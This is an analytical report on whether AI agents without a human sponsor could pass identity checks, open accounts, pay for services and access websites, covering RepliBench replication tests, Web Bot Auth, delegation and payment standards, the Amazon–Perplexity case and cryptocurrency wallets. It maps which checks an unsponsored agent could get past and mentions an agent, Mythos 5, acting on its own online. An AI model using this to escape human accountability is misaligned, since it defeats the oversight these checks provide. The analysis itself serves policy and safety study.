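Remote checks are vulnerable because the applicant controls the camera and the computer, so software could have produced what appears to be live video of a face. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person on a stolen driver's license. The recommended defences include authenticating the camera, protecting the connection between the device and the server, and analysing the images for signs of forgery. NIST added controls for such attacks when it revised the guidelines, but it does not treat AI as a separate kind of threat,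 and the same controls apply whether a person or a program made the fake.

Better AI helps an applicant much more with some of these steps than with others. A model might generate a flawless picture of a driver's license, but the application should still fail if the license number isn't in the state's records. A real person's stolen details would match the records, and the face check would then be the main obstacle. The image checks are therefore capability-gap barriers, which become less effective as models improve, while the records check depends on information that a model can't generate.

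NIST defines three levels of assurance for identity checks. A service can carry out the first two remotely with no employee watching, and NIST describes the second as protecting against "basic evidence falsification". To protect against advanced forgeries, it recommends the third level, which requires a trained employee to deal with the applicant at a physical site and collect a fingerprint, face scan or similar.

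Official fraud figures are too broad to show how often identity checks fail. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports filed in 2021, or 42%, were related to identity. Those reports covered about $212 billion. But these are suspicions rather than proven frauds, and the total combines stolen identities with invented, or "synthetic", ones.

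FinCEN's alert of November 2024 is more useful here, although it gave no count. In it, FinCEN reported that criminals had opened accounts with fraudulent identities they were suspected of producing with generative AI. Remote checks at real financial institutions have therefore accepted AI-made fakes at least sometimes, in frauds directed by people.

### What models have managed in tests

AISI's *RepliBench* introduced tests of whether an AI could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text codes. In another, it had to produce a picture of a made-up identity card and a matching selfie that would fool a simple customer check. In 2025, the best models could not produce such fakes by themselves.

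The *RepliBench* paper covers five models and 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups. Models could rent computing power from cloud companies but failed the identity check completely. Some drew crude ID cards out of simple shapes. AISI concluded that models would have serious trouble getting into the traditional financial system without human help, though it expected better image generators to raise the scores substantially.

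The later trend figures, in which two models passed 60% by summer 2025, don't show whether this happened, because UK AISI gives no separate score for the identity check. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the leading models were best at obtaining computing power and money. But the simplified setting matters a lot for sign-ups, because simulated text codes arrive without anyone buying a SIM card and a simulated bank has no fraud department.

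Image generators have improved so much since early 2025 that the strongest models of December 2026 would probably pass the simple identity check. That would be little evidence that they could get past a bank that compares the card with outside records. The incidents of July 2026 are newer and took place on real websites, but the agents managed to open only email and software-sharing accounts, which are much easier to get than bank accounts.

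### Where an agent with no sponsor would get stuck

Requiring a phone number is the lowest check that has clearly stopped such an agent, mainly because the agent had no money. With a few dollars to spend online, Mythos 5 might have bought a number and avoided hundreds of actions. Phone checks are therefore a weak barrier to an agent with any income, and how it would receive and spend that income matters more.

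There is no confirmed case of an AI agent opening a bank account entirely by itself. This is only moderate evidence that bank checks work, because few people have tested them with current models and a success could go unreported. The criminals described in FinCEN's alert passed these checks with forged identities. It is less clear whether an agent could choose a usable identity, complete the application and keep the account open without human help.

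Requiring a visit to an office is a much stronger barrier because an AI agent would need a person to go in its place. The office would then record that person's face and probably a fingerprint.

Banks could settle much of this by letting independent evaluators run the strongest agents against their real application systems, with regulators' permission. Some agents would use invented identities, and others would try to impersonate consenting volunteers. For each application, the evaluators would record whether the account opened, which check stopped it if not, and whether the account still worked three months later. Because a bank could stop every fake application by refusing everyone, they would also need to record how many genuine customers the same checks turned away.

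The reason for each failure would matter as much as the success rate. If most applications failed because the faces or documents looked wrong, the next generation of models might well get through, but better models would not help much if the cause was that no outside record matched the applicant. The evaluators should also run the test at several banks, first with fraud lists switched off and then with them on, to find out whether an agent refused by one bank can succeed at another.

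## Services that let agents identify themselves and act for a user

Phone codes and document checks assume that the applicant is a person, so an agent has to use its user's identity to pass them. Several companies and standards bodies are building systems in which the agent instead identifies itself as software and shows whose permission it has.

These services use three kinds of standard. One identifies the software making a request, another records what the user has allowed it to do, and a third handles payment. The permission and payment standards still need a person to act, but only once at the start instead of at every step. The identity standard doesn't need a person, which limits what it can prove.

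### Signing a request

Websites usually recognise a well-behaved bot by its network address or by its user-agent string, a line of text in which the program gives its name. Anyone can copy the string, and addresses change hands when operators rent servers. Web Bot Auth uses a digital signature instead. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working draft in September 2026. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

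1. As with a passkey, the agent's operator keeps a private key. It publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs parts of the request with the private key. The signed parts include the website's address and the signature's expiry time.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature and a line called Signature-Agent, which gives the web address of the public key.
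4. The website, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later visits.
5. The website decides whether to let the agent in.

A valid signature proves that the sender holds the private key matching a public key published at that address. If the address belongs to Google, the website's owner can reasonably conclude that Google operates the agent. If the address is unfamiliar, the owner can tell only that the same party has returned. The signature is not evidence that the agent means well or that a user agreed to the request. The working group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes user authentication from its scope.

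An operator with a bad reputation can also move to a new address and start again. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

A basic signature covers the website but not the specific page, so anyone who captured one could reuse it across the whole site until it expired. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Websites could reject signatures they have already seen, but Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, found none that checked for reuse. This is a fairly small weakness because encrypted connections make signatures hard to capture.

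An agent with no sponsor could create a key in a fraction of a second and would then only need a place to publish it. Web Bot Auth therefore doesn't require a human or keep such an agent out. How a website treats the agent depends on which addresses the site trusts.

### Getting permission from a user

OAuth is the usual way to let one online service use an account at another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. If an agent takes the calendar's place, the messages go in this order:

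1. The agent sends the user to the airline's login page with a list of the scopes it wants, such as permission to read bookings.
2. The user logs in, reads the list and agrees.
3. The airline issues a short-lived code, which the agent exchanges for an access token.
4. The agent includes the token in each request, and the airline checks it.
5. If the user later revokes the permission, the airline stops accepting the token or refuses to renew it.

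OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was away. A user who consents once may therefore have an agent reading their bookings for months, and that single approval can cover thousands of actions.

Ordinary OAuth doesn't always show who performed those actions. South recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that the airline's records show whether Ann or her agent changed a booking.

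A user's permission is harder to verify when agents pass work to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes permission passes only once, from one program to one service. If Ann's agent gives part of a job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, no standard ready for everyday use lets every service trace the permission back to Ann. The proposal *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to check the whole chain and would prevent agents from passing on more permission than they had.

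*Authenticated Delegation* proposes a fuller set of documents. The user first logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for people to other websites, and registers the agent there. The agent can then present three tokens:

- **A user token**, which identifies the user and comes from the identity provider.
- **An agent token**, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
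- **A delegation token**, which the user signs. It refers to the other two tokens and gives the agent's permissions, an expiry time and a way to check whether the user has revoked them.

The tokens identify a person who can be held responsible only if the provider knows who the user is. The paper allows an ordinary email account to serve as the user's identity, and Mythos 5 got one in July 2026 without money or a phone number. An agent with such an account could register as its own user and delegate to itself, and every signature would be valid even though there was no person to sue. If a bank or government had supplied the user's identity, the same three tokens would identify a real person. Delegation standards only pass along an identity check that somebody has already done.

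The paper also considers a user's plain-language limits too ambiguous to enforce alone, since a model may misread a phrase like "sensitive data". It suggests that an AI translate them into formal rules, such as a list of folders the agent may open, and that the user check these before they take effect. This adds another human step, though again at the start.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes IDs for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration number. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its ID to look up information about it. Chan thinks IDs are most justified where an AI makes financial transactions or contacts real people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes an identifier that links each action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

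These IDs are most useful after something has gone wrong, when they help investigators identify which of perhaps a million copies of a model was responsible and who it was working for. They are less useful for controlling access. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that thieves could steal IDs, and that a service that also deals with ordinary software, which has no IDs, could struggle to require them. An agent could presumably pose as ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in its November update that it was too early to tell whether agent identity systems would work at scale.

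### Signed instructions to pay

When a customer disputes a purchase, the bank has to work out whether the customer wanted it, which is harder if an agent did the shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to settle the question with mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorized. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds, an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate.

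If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs its offer. The user then approves the exact items and price by signing a Cart Mandate, and the payment goes through. If the user will be away, they sign an Intent Mandate beforehand, for example for two concert tickets at no more than $200 in total. The agent can then buy the tickets while the user is away, and the signed mandate is evidence that the user agreed to that kind of purchase. Card networks have added their own ways to identify agents and record what the user authorized.

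A mandate can't show that the agent understood the request. If a user asks for seats together and the agent buys two at opposite ends of the hall, all the signatures may still be valid. Mandates also work only at shops that have adopted them. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined the websites of four large merchants and found that none signed an offer before an agent would have to decide, so the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms.

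An absent user's price limit can also be hard to apply. The same researchers scanned 330 online stores with a simple program that looked for the full price of one item, including tax and delivery. It could work out the total at 18 stores and definitely could not at 178, mostly because tax information was missing. The program never went to the checkout, where many stores add tax. An agent that did would often see the total before paying, but it might have to start a purchase at every store to compare prices.

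### European rules when the user is away

EU law makes it harder for an agent to pay while its user is absent. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a customer who starts an electronic payment must normally authenticate with two different kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, that authentication must apply to a specific amount and payee. An Intent Mandate that lets an agent buy tickets under €200 from any seller specifies neither the exact amount nor the payee, so signing it in advance would not normally satisfy the rule.

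Payment companies may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, with limits on how many they let through in a row, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. They may also skip it for payees on a customer's trusted list and, if their fraud rates are low enough, for payments of up to €500. An agent can't rely on these exceptions because the payment companies decide whether to use them.

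The other way to avoid the rule is for the shop to start the payment. The customer authenticates once, when agreeing that the shop may charge them, and the shop can take later payments without another check. If the agreement didn't fix the amount and the charge is more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund.

This suits an agent that reorders groceries from the same supermarket every week. It is much less suited to an agent that searches the whole web, because the user has no agreement with a shop the agent has just found. A regulator might also decide that a payment was the customer's if the customer's agent submitted it.

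In Europe, an agent may need its user's approval again at each new shop or for each larger payment. US law has no equivalent general requirement, so American banks and card networks have more freedom to accept a single approval in advance.

### How Cloudflare and Stripe combine the pieces

The protocol that Cloudflare and Stripe introduced in April 2026 combines identity, permission and payment in one procedure. For a user who is new to Cloudflare and already has a card on file with Stripe, it works like this:

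| Step | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Sign in to Stripe | **The user** |
| Request the catalogue of services and choose from it | The agent |
| Accept Cloudflare's terms of service | **The user** |
| Vouch for the user's identity | Stripe |
| Create an account automatically and issue an access token | Cloudflare |
| Supply a payment token, with a default limit of $100 a month per provider | Stripe |
| Buy a domain and put the app online | The agent |

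Signing in is a secret-based barrier, so an agent that controlled the user's logged-in computer could probably get past it. The user must also accept the terms, which is an accountability-based barrier because it makes someone the customer responsible for the bill.

According to Cloudflare, users who already have a Cloudflare account must also grant access to it through OAuth, and those without a payment method must add one. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* therefore lists four human actions, including setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code, though that decision is part of how developers work rather than a condition of opening the account.

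The spending limit applies to each provider separately, so an agent's total spending can be much higher. InfoQ reports that several dozen providers had joined, and an agent that used thirty of them could spend $3,000 a month without exceeding any limit. The limit also doesn't prevent small mistakes. A commenter on the forum Hacker News noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the prompt asked for the domain superseal.club but the agent picked superseal.cc. Someone approving that purchase might have caught the error.

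The providers include Twilio, which supplies phone numbers, and AgentMail. An agent with a sponsor may therefore be able to get a phone number, which Mythos 5 couldn't do, although national rules on phone customers still apply.

Cloudflare also invites any platform with signed-in users to play the same role as Stripe. Stripe is a payment company with good reasons to know who its users are, but a small coding platform might know only their email addresses. If many such platforms joined, an agent could look for the least careful one, as it can with hosting companies, though it would still need the platform to supply a way to pay. InfoQ found no comparable scheme at the three largest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all still required a person to create the account.

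### "Know your agent"

Several companies now sell "know your agent" checks. The name is modelled on "know your customer", but the law does not impose a comparable duty for most agent checks, so a business can choose how much of a scheme to adopt.

KYA-OS is one of the more open schemes. Vouched, a company that sells identity verification, donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group, in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* lists three levels of compliance. The lowest uses existing kinds of login token, so a business could claim to support the scheme while changing little. The highest adds permanent audit records and management of an agent's identity over its lifetime.

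The foundation's only evidence that KYA-OS works is "early demonstrations" in which agents bought things for consumers. It gives no figures for fraud prevented or legitimate agents turned away, and the announcement comes from the organisations promoting the scheme. KYA-OS may prove well designed, but there is not yet good reason to think it prevents fraud.

### Who signs and who checks

Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 products in their 2025 index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six used user-agent strings that resembled the Chrome browser's, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI.

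Google has since begun testing signatures. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company signs only some requests from Google-Agent and advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the websites that verify signatures. Google reports that the major bot-detection and content-delivery services support Web Bot Auth, so some websites may be checking signatures without their owners knowing. The surveys that do exist measure other standards:

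- Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains and found fewer than 15 that published either of two newer kinds of file describing a site's tools to agents, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026).
- De Valois-Franklin and colleagues looked for a profile for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for agent checkouts, and found one on 28 of 429 merchant sites. Of those 28, 21 pointed to storefronts on a single commerce platform, so most of this adoption may reflect one company's decision.

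The share of agent traffic that carries a signature is also unknown. DataDome's *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) reports that 80% of AI agents don't properly identify themselves. That is a share of agents rather than requests, so the identified share of traffic could be well above 20% if the largest operators identify themselves more often than small ones.

DataDome also visited about 700,000 websites with a program that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT, and 79.7% let it in. Most websites let in nearly any program, so many of these probably never checked the name. The result may therefore overstate the need for signatures, which DataDome's customers might pay it to check. Impersonation of well-known agents also seems fairly rare. Perplexity was the worst affected in DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* (2026), and only about 2.4% of the requests claiming to come from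 its bot were fraudulent.

Most websites admit agents that don't sign their requests, so agents have little reason to sign. Because so few do, websites have little reason to check signatures. A company that handles traffic for many websites could change this by checking signatures for all of them, but it would then have a great deal of power over which agents got in.

### New choke points

The people who started the IETF working group anticipated this problem. Their *DRAFT Charter* warned that the design should not introduce new "choke points" around bot identity, and asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and websites. The approved charter is milder, mentioning the extra burden on both and promising care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

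Anyone can publish a key under the standard, but companies that build lists of trusted agents on top of it could shut some operators out. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes its list of signed agents, which operators apply to join through a form on the company's dashboard. An operator Cloudflare rejected could lose access to many websites at once. Cloudflare also employs one of the standard's two authors and sells tools that block bots, though that doesn't mean it will treat applicants unfairly.

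Singh argues that such lists can cover tens of well-known operators but not hundreds of thousands of small ones. Some small operators can instead use a hosting platform that signs requests for them, but they lose that identity if they switch hosts.

Singh's solution is a shared directory that publishes the public keys of many small operators, while each operator keeps its own private key. Singh's organisation runs software of this kind, so it would benefit if the idea were widely adopted. The directory could also become a choke point itself, since an outage would affect every operator in it.

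Each directory would publish how it checks its members. An agent with no sponsor could pass the lightest check, which would establish only that an operator holds its key, but could not honestly pass the strictest, which would verify the operator's legal identity. Websites that accepted only the strictest check would therefore require an accountable person or company, even though Web Bot Auth does not.

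The working group's concern about openness therefore conflicts with the hope that steps requiring a human will keep unsponsored agents out. A list that is hard to join will exclude some honest students and small businesses along with unsponsored agents, while one that is easy to join will let both in.

The design may still change. The group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but it adopted the signature protocol as a working draft only in September. At its July meeting, it gave 40 minutes each to the signature protocol and a proposal called Anonymous Bot Authentication, according to the IETF (2026) agenda.

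### What would show that no person is needed

Growth in signed requests or agent purchases would not show that services had stopped requiring a person, because nearly all of those agents could be working for somebody. The clearest evidence of that change would be a provider that knowingly kept an account open for an agent that wasn't acting for anyone, but an audit could find less obvious cases.

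Auditors would take a random sample of accounts that agents had opened, ask the provider who owed the bill for each, and contact those people. If some did not exist or had never heard of the account, the provider would be letting agents open accounts without a customer who is answerable for them. The auditors would then need to find out whether the provider had dropped the requirement for such a customer or failed to enforce it, because only dropping it would mean that the provider had decided it no longer needed a human.

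Researchers could also give an agent a signing key, a web address and a small prepaid budget, but no name or documents to present. The agent would apply for accounts with a hundred providers and answer their questions truthfully. Because the researchers would be its actual sponsors, the test would measure only whether providers ask about a sponsor. If most opened an account without asking and kept it open for three months, those providers would have eliminated the human step. The step would only have moved earlier if most asked who would be responsible for the agent.

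## May a website keep agents out?

A customer can give an agent permission to use her Amazon account, but Amazon may not want the agent on its site. A signature can help Amazon recognise the agent, but it doesn't settle whether Amazon may refuse it. The main American test case so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company. Amazon lost in a federal appeals court in August 2026, but the ruling left websites with several other ways to keep agents out.

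### Blocks, terms and lawsuits

Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors are asked to avoid. The file can't block access, so an agent that never reads it can still load those pages. Even so, Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, used these files in July 2025 to announce that agents may not complete a purchase without a final review step.

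Terms of service are a contract, so they bind the people and companies that agree to them. In 2024 a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not stop the company Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out. If an agent clicks "I agree", any obligation would fall on the person or company it acts for.

A website can block the agent itself by refusing requests from certain network addresses or from software that its bot detection recognises. Blocking is difficult if the agent works inside the customer's own browser. Closing the customer's account is more reliable, but the website loses a customer.

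| Measure | Does it stop the program? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Only if the developer built the program to obey it | Usually nobody |
| Terms of service | No | People and companies that agreed to them |
| Blocking | Yes, if the website recognises the program | Nobody, though evading a block can count against a person in court |
| Closing an account | Yes, until the program gets another account | The account holder |
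| Lawsuit | Only if the defendant changes the program or turns it off | People and companies that a court can identify and reach |

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Identifying the assistant in the user-agent string would have let Amazon recognize and block it, but Perplexity declined to do so.

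Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On October 31, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later.

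Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is in progress. She found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity had its customers' permission but not Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

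The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then put it on hold during the appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). On August 4, a three-judge panel threw it out. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on September 10 the court left its decision in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

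### Who "accessed" Amazon?

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges' reasoning had four steps:

1. "Whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one that accessed Amazon.
2. Accessing a computer means entering the computer system itself.
3. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
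4. The user therefore accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity probably did not.

The panel reached the same result under the California law. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that, under Amazon's theory, people could face criminal charges for shopping with an AI browser.

The third step matters most because the first rules out the software but not Perplexity, the company whose servers chose where to click. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could say "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity is then entering Amazon's computers, according to a report on Stockopedia. The panel rejected that view because of which machine sent the requests.

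That is a reasonable way to read a law about entering computers, but it makes liability depend on where the agent's browser runs, which most users would never notice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025 with a browser that ran on OpenAI's servers. Such an agent could press the same buttons on Amazon as one running on the user's computer, yet a court might decide that its developer had accessed the store.

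### Why Facebook won a similar case

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social-media accounts together. With its users' consent, it used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its network address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses.

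The court held that Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving its letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a website can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their accounts with it. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, since the bank doesn't have to let him in just because the friend gave permission.

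Amazon's case also involved a warning, a block and a workaround. The panel distinguished the two cases by how the software worked. Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The 2016 court had also focused on whether Power Ventures had permission, and simply assumed the company had accessed Facebook's servers.

The panel found a closer match in a 2022 case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. A district court had declined to treat that collection as access. Comet's assistant does more than the extension, since it clicks and buys, but neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

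*Power Ventures* is still good law, so a website can revoke a company's access if that company's own servers connect to it. The 2026 decision may encourage developers to build agents that run on the user's device instead.

### What the judges did not decide

The judges considered whether Amazon would probably win, based on the evidence available early in the case. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant under other laws, such as tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract.

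According to the law firm ZwillGen, they did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires for this kind of claim. A claim can fail on the loss requirement alone. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by inducing another company to access Ryanair's website. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved the loss.

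The panel also accepted that the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or communicated more directly with a website's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that greater control by the AI company could matter too. Autonomy could soon become an issue. A user who asks for a particular brand of coffee has clearly chosen to visit the shop, but it is less clear that she has accessed Amazon if she told an agent months ago to keep the kitchen stocked and it picks the shops itself.

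### Security, disclosure and the choice of assistant

Amazon says it wants agents to be open about what they are and to respect a shop's decision not to take part. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" from agents that enter secure systems. The risk is real, because prompt injection could misdirect an agent that is logged in to a customer's account.

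The appeals court was not persuaded that Perplexity's assistant had caused serious harm. According to Cooley, the judges found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and gave little weight to its complaint that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

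Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose who helps them shop, and called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, which an agent can ignore. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in court. EFF considers the ruling legally and technically right because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

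EFF's argument is strongest for a browser that helps people do what they could do themselves. When someone opens a page in an ordinary browser, the visitor is that person, not the browser's maker. But an agent can decide what to click, which an ordinary browser usually doesn't do, and the website has to deal with the result if the agent clicks the wrong thing.

Websites can block agents that identify themselves, which makes disclosure a difficult compromise even though it takes away none of an agent's abilities. To identify its agents, Perplexity would have had to trust Amazon not to block them, after Amazon had already said they were unwelcome. As long as websites can block agents this way, developers whose agents are unpopular with websites have a good reason not to identify them.

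### Can a contract do what the hacking law did not?

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit wrote that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through "private terms of service for its users". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21 that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If that evidence changes the court's understanding of how the assistant communicates, the hacking claims could become stronger again.

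An earlier case suggests that contract claims can work. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, was probably not breaking the CFAA. The case went back to a lower court, which found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

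Websites in the EU may also be able to restrict automated collection by contract. PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison site, took flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that restricted automated collection. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that EU database law did not prevent Ryanair from imposing such limits on data that the law didn't protect. National law still determined whether the contract was valid.

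In both cases, the website could point to a company that had accepted its terms. Perplexity's position is less clear, because the people shopping on Amazon are its users. A contract claim would therefore have to answer some questions that the appeals court did not:

- **Did Perplexity itself agree to Amazon's terms?** If it did, Amazon could sue it for breaking its own promise, as LinkedIn did with hiQ.
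- **If only the users agreed, is Perplexity liable for leading them to break the terms?** Amazon would need a legal theory that reaches a company outside the contract.
- **What would Amazon get if it won?** Its losses may be small, since the agent is buying things from it. An order to keep the agent out would be worth much more than damages.

If Amazon won on either of the first two questions and then obtained such an order, that would show that contract law can keep agents out where the hacking law did not. If Amazon could enforce its terms only against its own customers, it could sue only people it wants to keep as customers, so it would probably close accounts or block software instead.

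In comments on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman writes that websites need some power to turn away hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they should. If every website's terms could create serious liability, people would have to check that they had permission before using an assistant on any site.

### Different shops, different rules

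Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, on September 20 without waiting for the courts, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon told customers in a popup that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". It objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see people's passwords and uses them from secure storage.

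The Perplexity ruling may not help Meta much. If Muse logs in to customers' accounts from Meta's own servers, it resembles Power Ventures more than Comet. The ruling also only makes one kind of lawsuit harder to win. It doesn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent, and Amazon can keep blocking agents without going to court. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

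Unlike Amazon, Walmart let Muse in for Black Friday. Both companies are huge retailers dealing with the same agent, so their different choices probably have more to do with business than with security. Bishop (2026) describes a wider fight over who will control the relationship with the customer in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

The online marketplace eBay took a middle position. Its user agreement, revised in February 2026, prohibits agents that try to place orders without human review unless eBay has given permission. Like Shopify's notice, this lets people use agents to find products but requires a human step before payment. eBay can waive that step for a partner at any time, so the rule is better evidence that eBay wants control over agents than that it will always require human review.

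### An agent with no customer behind it

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning protected Perplexity because a customer with her own account was using the assistant in her own browser. The ruling gives no obvious right of access to an agent with no user, since nobody has lent it an account or asked it to visit the shop.

The same reasoning could also make it harder to take legal action over such an agent. If only a person can "access" a computer under the CFAA, the website's owner has to find someone responsible, such as whoever launched the agent or runs the server it uses, and show that this person accessed the website intentionally. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If the agent acted in a way that nobody wanted or expected, the owner might have trouble showing that any person intended the access.

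Terms of service have a similar weakness, because a court can't collect damages from software. The website could still block the agent, close its account or ask the agent's hosting company to cut it off, all without suing anyone. But blocks can be evaded. When Amazon blocked Comet, the company that makes Comet released an update that got around the block, and Amazon could ask a judge to order that company to stop. A capable agent with no sponsor might write such an update itself, and Amazon would then have no company to take to court.

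## Can cryptocurrency replace a bank account?

Banks must identify their customers, and a website can close an agent's account. Nobody has to approve an account for a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, so a program can send and receive money without applying to anyone. For an agent with no sponsor, this is the most obvious way to pay its own costs. How well it works depends on where the agent gets its first coins and what it can buy with them.

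### How a program holds and spends coins

A cryptocurrency stores its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and update together. To create an address on the ledger, a program picks a very large random number, called a private key, calculates a public key from it, and derives the address from the public key. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no internet connection, because nobody has to approve an address before it can receive money. A wallet is the software or device that stores the keys.

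Suppose an agent wants to send $20 worth of coins to a hosting company:

1. The agent writes a short message containing the company's address, the amount and the fee it will pay.
2. It signs the message with its private key.
3. It sends the message to computers on the network, which check that the signature matches the agent's address and that the address holds enough coins.
4. One of those computers adds the payment to the next block of entries, and the others update their copies.

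None of these steps requires a name. But anyone who copies the private key can spend the coins, and the person who runs the agent's server can often read that key. An agent has sole control of its money only if nobody else can read the key.

Users usually have to pay the transaction fee, often called gas, in the network's own coin. So an agent that holds only another token may be unable to move it unless someone else pays the fee.

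A new address also holds no coins. Most people get coins by buying them from an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money and generally asks for identification. An agent could instead earn coins by selling a service, receive them as a gift or steal them. When Mythos 5 needed to pay for a phone number in July 2026, it could have made a wallet for free, but its search for coins to put in one failed.

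### Paying for a single web request

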